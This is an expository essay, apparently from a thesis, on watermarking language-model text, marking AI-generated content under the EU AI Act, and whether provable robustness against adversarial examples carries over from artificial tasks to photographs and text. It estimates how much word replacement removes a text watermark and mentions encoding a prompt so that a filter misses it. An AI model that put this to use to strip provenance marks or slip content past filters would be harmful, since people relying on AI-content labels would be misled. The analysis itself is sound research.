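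Text can carry a watermark in its choice of words. A language model produces text one token at a time by assigning a probability to each possible next token and drawing one at random. A watermarking program replaces the random draw with a pseudorandom one that depends on a secret key and the preceding text.

Suppose the model gives two words a probability of one half each. The program computes a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 from the key and the last 20 words, and picks the first word if the number is below one half. The choice looks random to a reader without the key, but someone with the key can recompute the number and check that the choice agrees with it. Over 100 such choices, watermarked text agrees every time, while ordinary text agrees about 50 times. The chance that ordinary text agrees all 100 times is less than one in 10³⁰.

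SynthID-Text, a system from Google DeepMind, uses a more elaborate version of this idea. It draws several candidate tokens from the model and holds a knockout tournament between them. Pseudorandom scores from the key decide each round. The winning tokens score higher than chance would give, and the detector looks for this excess.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir designed a watermark with a stronger guarantee. If one-way functions exist, no efficient test without the key can distinguish the watermarked model from the original, even by querying it as many times as the test's running time allows. The scheme adds the mark only where the model's output is unpredictable enough, because the watermark can't influence the next word when only one word is possible.

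A collection of such watermarked text would contain the same kind of hidden pattern that the learner-side constructions plant in artificial data. The sentences read normally, and no efficient statistical test can tell them from unmarked text without a short key that reveals the pattern. An efficient learner without the key could not find the pattern from any feasible number of examples. This makes it harder to argue that ordinary-looking language could never contain hidden structure. It isn't evidence that people's own writing does, since somebody had to build the watermark and keep the key.

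The watermark would not help a classifier that judges the content of the text. A useful watermark has to survive light editing, so it will often survive an edit that reverses the meaning, such as inserting the word "not" into a long answer. The second and fifth items on the checklist conflict here.

Heavier editing removes the mark. In the example with 20 preceding words, each changed word spoils the number at its own position and the next 20. Replacing 5% of the words at random leaves about a third of the choices with their original word and context, so around 67 of 100 choices agree with the key. Ordinary text would reach that only about once in 2,000 cases, so the detector still has good evidence. Replacing 20% of the words leaves fewer than 1% of the choices intact, and a text of this length looks unmarked. Designers can make the mark harder to remove by using fewer preceding words, but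 then the same pseudorandom numbers recur more often, which makes the mark easier to notice or copy.

Text can also carry hidden content without a watermark. For example, a prompt to a language model can contain encoded text that a simpler filter fails to decode.

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative systems to put marks of this general kind on their output, in a machine-readable form. The Act's transparency duties apply from 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's press release of 10 June, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026). From then on, anyone who publishes deepfakes or AI-generated text on matters of public interest must label them clearly, and users must be told when they are talking to a chatbot.

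The accompanying code of practice is voluntary and sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. Independent experts wrote it, according to *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Munch, 2026). The duties will probably increase the amount of marked data, but they cannot make an unmarked item trustworthy, because its provider may have ignored the law or a user may have removed the mark.

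### Proving origin and proving a label

All of these marks identify the source of something, whether a sensor, token, domain, camera or language model. A classifier usually has to determine something else, such as whether an e-mail is spam or whether a picture shows a cat. A photograph can be authentic and still show a misleading scene, and a picture of a cat still shows a cat if it is marked as AI-generated.

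In the artificial tasks, a proof of origin is enough because the attacker must start from an input it did not choose, and the underlying classifier rarely misclassifies such an input when it is unmodified.

A spammer isn't in that position, because the spammer writes the message before anyone signs it. Suppose a filter wrongly accepts 1% of spam messages, and the spammer can test drafts on a copy of the filter. If the errors on different drafts were independent, the chance that at least one of 1,000 drafts gets through would be above 99.99%. The spammer then signs that draft with a valid key, and the signature protects the message only from changes made after signing.

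The same applies to pictures. Someone can put a sticker on a traffic sign so that a classifier misreads it, and an uncompromised camera will still sign the photograph. The attacker never alters the file, so the signature remains valid. To count such an attack as tampering, the signer would need a record of what the sign looked like before, which a camera does not have.

A signer could vouch for the label itself. A road authority could fix a small code to each stop sign containing the word "stop", the location and the authority's signature. A car that read the code and checked the signature would know what the sign means, however strange it looks, and the location would stop anyone from using a copy of the code elsewhere. But the car would be reading a message and would no longer need to classify the picture. The second construction by Garg and colleagues, in which the signature alone determines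 the label, has the same drawback. Most photographs and text have no such authority, and their labels depend on what the content shows or means.

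## Whether artificial constructions say anything about real tasks

Nobody has found a feature of photographs or speech that works like the signature in Garg and colleagues' task. Researchers have proven a gap between efficient and unbounded attackers only for artificial tasks. Theorists disagree about what these tasks imply for real data, but they all treat extending the results to natural data as an open problem.

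### Doubts about hard-to-learn tasks in nature

Degwekar and colleagues doubt that tasks like theirs occur naturally. By their converse theorem, any such task would yield a one-way function, and they would be very surprised if image classification did. They therefore suggest, optimistically, that if a natural task has a robust classifier, an efficient algorithm can probably learn one, and researchers just haven't found that algorithm yet.

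This argument would be a proof by contradiction only if one-way functions did not exist, and most cryptographers believe they do. The theorem therefore gives no reason to think that image classification is easy to learn robustly. It would still be surprising to get a one-way function from image classification, since somebody could then build an encryption scheme out of pictures of cats and dogs. That expectation is reasonable, but it rests on cryptographers' experience and is not a proof. It is also weakened by a point Degwekar and colleagues make, that their theorem needs a universal attacker and images could be hard to learn robustly even if none exists.

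Bubeck and colleagues argue that adversarial examples may be an unavoidable result of the learner's limited computing power. They say the most important question for this thesis is whether hardness can be proved for natural distributions. They present their hidden-subspace task as evidence for the thesis, but they prove only that the thesis could be true.

Theorists have built artificial tasks for the rival explanations too. Fawzi and co-authors described a task on which no classifier is robust. Schmidt and co-authors described one on which ordinary learning needs only a single example, while robust learning in d dimensions needs on the order of √d examples, or about 55 for a small colour photograph if we ignore constants. Degwekar and colleagues described one on which robust classifiers exist but none is efficient. The strips with a majority vote pose no difficulty. Since theorists can build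 a task to fit almost any explanation, building one doesn't show which explanation fits photographs.

Bubeck and colleagues apply a similar standard to an example from Gilmer and co-authors, who trained networks to tell points on one high-dimensional sphere from points on a larger one and found adversarial examples near most points. Bubeck and colleagues reply that the difficulty is specific to those networks, because a simple rule based on the length of the input is robust. This objection does not apply to their own task for algorithms in the statistical query model, but that task is no more like photographs than the spheres are.

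### Hard to learn and hard to attack

Both doubts concern tasks that are hard to learn robustly, whereas computational robustness needs classifiers that are hard to attack. The doubts are still intuitive here, but the reasoning behind them applies less well. If photographs contained a mark that worked like a digital signature, one-way functions would have to exist, and Degwekar and colleagues' surprise would apply in full. But adversarial examples could be hard to find for some other reason. No one has proved that this would yield an encryption scheme made from cat pictures, so there would be less reason for surprise.

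The two kinds of hardness also differ in whether they make sense for a single distribution. Hardness of learning only makes sense for a collection of possible tasks. If everyone who used Degwekar and colleagues' keyed task used the same key, an algorithm with that key written into it could output the robust classifier without using any examples. Bubeck and colleagues define a classification task as a family of pairs of distributions, and their theorem uses a family whose size is exponential in a power of the dimension.

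There is only one distribution of photographs. If an efficient robust classifier for it exists, then some algorithm produces that classifier by ignoring the training data and outputting it directly. To show that photographs are hard to learn robustly, a theorist would therefore need to define a family of distributions that photographs might have had, and nobody has a good way to do that.

This problem doesn't arise for the attacker, because each test image is a new puzzle and stored solutions to old ones don't help. Garg and colleagues accordingly define their problems with one distribution for each input size, and name MNIST and CIFAR-10 as examples. So the claim that a classifier of photographs is hard to attack is better defined than the claim that photographs are hard to classify robustly, although nobody has proved either.

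If Degwekar and colleagues' optimism is right, an efficient learner could find an image classifier that no attacker can fool, so computational robustness would be unnecessary for images. Garg and colleagues' most striking example, which adds signatures to a hard-to-learn task, depends on the opposite assumption. They claim only that no efficient learner produces a classifier that is robust against unbounded attackers on this task, although Gluch and colleagues describe it as a task where no such classifier exists.

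### What one example settles

Garg and colleagues anticipate the objection that their result is "an ad hoc phenomenon" with no bearing on problems such as image classification. They first reply that, before their work, no one had proved that computational hardness could help robust learning at all.

One example is enough to refute a general claim, so the signed task refutes the claim that robustness can only be information-theoretic. Few people seem to have made that claim outright, but according to Garg and colleagues, all the work on certified robustness assumes an unbounded attacker, as if no other kind of guarantee were available. They suggest certifying robustness against efficient attackers instead, which might give better guarantees for existing defences.

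The artificial constructions don't show how to certify that an image classifier is robust against efficient attackers, and it is hard to see how anyone could. In the task built on digital signatures, the proof converts any successful attack into a forged signature, so people can trust the classifier's robustness as much as they already trust the signature scheme. Nobody knows a similar conversion for a network that classifies photographs. A certificate for such a network would have to assume something like "no program with fewer than 10¹⁸ steps fools this network on more than 30% of images", which is the claim it was supposed to establish. Each newly trained network would also need a new assumption, without the decades of failed attacks that support a signature scheme.

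Garg and colleagues describe two possible worlds, a worse one in which efficient attackers find adversarial examples almost whenever they exist, and a better one in which machine learning can make use of computational hardness. They write that their task shows "we are living in the better world". By this definition, a single task where adversarial examples exist but efficient attackers can't find them is enough to put us in the better world, even if photographs, speech and text all behave as in the worse one. They leave the question open for images.

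### The size of the search space

The second reply is more ambitious. An attacker can alter a large input in exponentially many ways, so Garg and colleagues think there could be a huge gap between what efficient attackers and unbounded ones can find, perhaps in more natural tasks too.

The premise is true. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each a whole number from 0 to 255. If the attacker may change each value by up to 8 in either direction, there are up to 17 choices per value and up to about 10³⁷⁸⁰ altered images, too many for any computer to try.

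The search can be easy even though there are 10³⁷⁸⁰ possible alterations. Suppose a classifier multiplies each of an image's 3,072 values by a fixed weight, adds up the results, and answers "cat" if the total is positive. To reduce the total as much as possible, the attacker lowers every value with a positive weight by 8 and raises every value with a negative weight by 8. This takes 3,072 simple decisions and finds the best alteration. Neural networks are more complicated, but PGD fools undefended ones on nearly every image within a modest number of steps.

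The attack by Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, two of Garg's co-authors, likewise succeeds efficiently on inputs with independent coordinates, although those inputs can also be altered in exponentially many ways.

Guessing a signature is hard because a wrong guess gives no information about how to improve it. Suppose exactly one 256-bit string is valid. If the checking program showed how many bits of a guess were right, a forger could flip one bit at a time, keep the flips that helped, and finish within about 256 tries. A real checking program outputs only yes or no, so a forger who simply guesses needs about 2²⁵⁵ tries on average, even though the number of possible strings is the same.

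Image classifiers usually behave more like the first program. Their scores change gradually as the image changes, so an attacker can tell whether a small alteration has helped. Even without that guidance, search would be feasible unless adversarial examples were very rare. If one permitted alteration in a million fooled the network, an attacker who tried 10,000 random alterations per second would typically succeed within a few minutes.

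Some direct evidence comes from attacks on trained networks. Mądry, in *Machine Learning*, a set of MIT lecture slides, describes running gradient attacks from many starting points. The attacks produced many different altered images, but the network's error was about equally large on all of them. Mądry takes this to suggest that the attacks come close to the worst alteration within the budget. If so, a search with unlimited computation would gain little.

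The inference is plausible for ordinary networks but not safe in general. On Garg and colleagues' signed inputs, gradient attacks from different starting points would also give similar results, because the classifier would reject nearly every altered input, yet an adversarial example would still exist. PGD likewise missed planted counterexamples in the 2026 verification competition. Agreement between gradient attacks shows only that there are no better alterations of the kind that gradients lead to.

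A gap therefore requires a large space, because an efficient attacker could search a small one completely. It also requires that no shortcut exists. As evidence that none exists, Garg and colleagues point to defences that seem to resist attacks, but attackers have since broken many defences that once seemed robust.

### Problems that people design

Another argument against relevance is that cryptographers design their problems to be hard, while the images a camera records are not designed that way. Cryptographers choose the sizes, pick instances at random from a suitable distribution, and look for shortcuts to remove. This care matters because small changes can make a hard problem easy. For example, elementary algebra can solve learning parity with noise once the noise is removed.

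Even specialists often fail when they try to make hard problems. At a workshop held alongside the CRYPTO conference in August 2018, the cryptographer Boaz Barak described the choice of basic assumptions as "still more art than science", according to the abstracts in DIMACS's *Beyond Crypto* (2018). Barak also saw a partial return to an older pattern, in which one cryptographer proposes a scheme and another breaks it. If specialists fail so often, photographs seem unlikely to contain a hard problem by accident.

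This hope is often stated as a design goal. In *Cryptography & Machine Learning*, a lecture at the same conference, Goldwasser calls it a "Holy Grail" to build models in which causing a misclassification requires solving a cryptographically hard task. Goldwasser adds that this would need fine-grained hardness, meaning results about how long an attack takes, not only whether its running time is polynomial. Goldwasser proposes this goal for people who build classifiers and doesn't claim that images already contain such a task. Garg and colleagues also credit Mądry with raising the question in a talk at the workshop. The published abstract of that talk promises a principled way to reason about adversarial examples but doesn't mention computational hardness.

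The same lecture contains an older example of a proof about data unlike the examples used to motivate it. Kearns and co-authors asked in 1994 when an algorithm can learn to generate new samples from a distribution. Goldwasser illustrates the question with pictures of cats, successful college essays and Shakespeare's plays. She credits Naor with proving in 1995 that some distributions are too hard to imitate. That proof uses messages with digital signatures, and nobody can produce a new signed message without the secret key. This isn't evidence of how hard it is to generate pictures of cats.

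However, cryptographers did not design all the problems they rely on. Goldwasser notes that learning parity with noise came to cryptography from machine learning in 1993. The best known algorithm for it takes time that grows roughly as 2^(n/log n), where n is the length of the secret. Goldwasser (2020) writes in *The Emerging Role of Cryptography in Trustworthy AI* that a success in cryptography or machine learning has often given the other field an example of an impossible task. Bubeck and colleagues list other problems that are believed to be hard and were not invented to protect secrets. One is the planted clique problem, which involves finding a hidden group of points, all connected to one another, in an otherwise random network.

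So hard problems can arise without a cryptographer designing them, but in each of these cases a mathematician specified the distribution, such as a network with random connections and a hidden group of a suitable size. The distribution of photographs comes from light, lenses and people's choices of what to photograph. The argument from design justifies low expectations, particularly for a signature-like mark, which has to meet several requirements at once. It is weaker against the possibility that adversarial examples for some networks are hard to find, since that requires no key or mark.

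### General theorems and newer constructions

One theorem in Gluch and colleagues (2026) covers every learnable classification task, so it applies whether or not the task is natural. The theorem concerns two parties whose resources differ roughly quadratically, for example 10¹⁸ operations against 10⁹ if we ignore constants. For each task, the larger party has a single attack that works against every smaller defender and looks like ordinary data, a defence that withstands every smaller attacker, or both. Neither the attack nor the defence assumes a perturbation budget.

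They call this "good news either way", because a defender can either use the defence or stop looking for one. The theorem would apply to photographs if they met its learnability condition, even without hidden structure. But the proof treats attack and defence as a game and shows only that one side must have a good strategy, not which side that is for photographs.

The guarantees are also weak. In one of their settings, the attack makes every small defender wrong at least 21% of the time. The defence in the same setting only has to meet a standard that a user might find too low to count as a defence: either its error on the attacker's inputs is at most 54%, or it flags those inputs at a rate that differs from its rate on ordinary inputs by at least 0.1 percentage points.

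In the same paper, Gluch and colleagues use an artificial task as evidence about current AI systems. Zaremba and co-authors reported in 2025 that reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, often resist attacks better when they compute for longer. Gluch and colleagues construct a task in which computing for longer provably helps a model resist attacks. Each question encodes a stage of a long calculation that nobody can speed up by doing parts of it at the same time, and a correct answer is a later stage. Encryption hides which stage some of the questions encode. An attacker can feed a model's answers back to it as new questions until the questions reach a stage beyond anything its training had the resources to calculate. A model that calculates more after seeing the question can still answer.

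Gluch and colleagues call this formal evidence that extra computing at answer time can improve robustness, but it shows only that such an improvement is possible. They note that their defender doesn't use the trained model when it answers, so the extra computing is a separate calculation rather than longer reasoning by the model. They also cite an experimental finding that the construction could not have predicted. Wu and co-authors found that the benefit depends on hiding the model's reasoning from the attacker, and can reverse when the attacker sees it.

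### Whether anyone could test the claim

The last objection is that a pattern no efficient test can detect does not affect any measurement, so the idea that photographs contain one may not be a scientific hypothesis. Whether this objection is fair depends on exactly what is being claimed.

An attacker who wins the security game often enough refutes the claim that a given classifier is computationally robust. Garg and colleagues point out that the claim therefore meets the falsifiability standard Naor proposed for cryptographic assumptions in 2003. Some cryptographic claims do not meet it, because running their games takes an infeasible amount of computation.

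One fooled image doesn't refute a robustness claim unless the claimed risk is close to zero. Suppose someone claims that no attacker limited to a stated number of steps can fool a classifier on more than 10% of images, and an attacker within that limit plays the game on 1,000 fresh images and wins 150 times. If the claim were true, the number of wins would rarely exceed 130, so the claim is almost certainly false. Checking this takes 1,000 runs of the classifier. Garg and colleagues note that the game doesn't require a program that generates new images, so the images can come from a large collection.

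The step limit must be part of the claim. Otherwise, its defenders could dismiss every successful attack as inefficient. Mądry's group used several strong attacks, a public challenge and partial verification to test a network trained to resist attacks, but Mądry's slides include the caveat "We don't have a proof and verification is hard (for now)".

The further claim that adversarial examples exist but are out of reach is harder to test, since exact search can refute it for a particular image but cannot confirm it. The claim helps explain why a classifier is robust, but it matters little to someone using the classifier. If no feasible attacker can fool the classifier, it is equally safe whether or not adversarial examples exist.

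The objection applies best to the claim that photographs contain some undetectable pattern. By definition, an efficient test gives practically the same result with and without the pattern, so no number of failed tests should change anyone's estimate of the chance that such a pattern exists.

The claim is still meaningful because someone could confirm it. Without the key, no efficient test can detect Christ, Gunn and Zamir's watermark in text, but anyone can check for it once the key is public. If photographs had a similar key, finding it would confirm the claim.

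A pattern that nobody can check also can't protect a classifier. If someone proposed a procedure for checking photographs, others could test whether it accepts unaltered ones, then try to alter a photograph without the procedure detecting the change.
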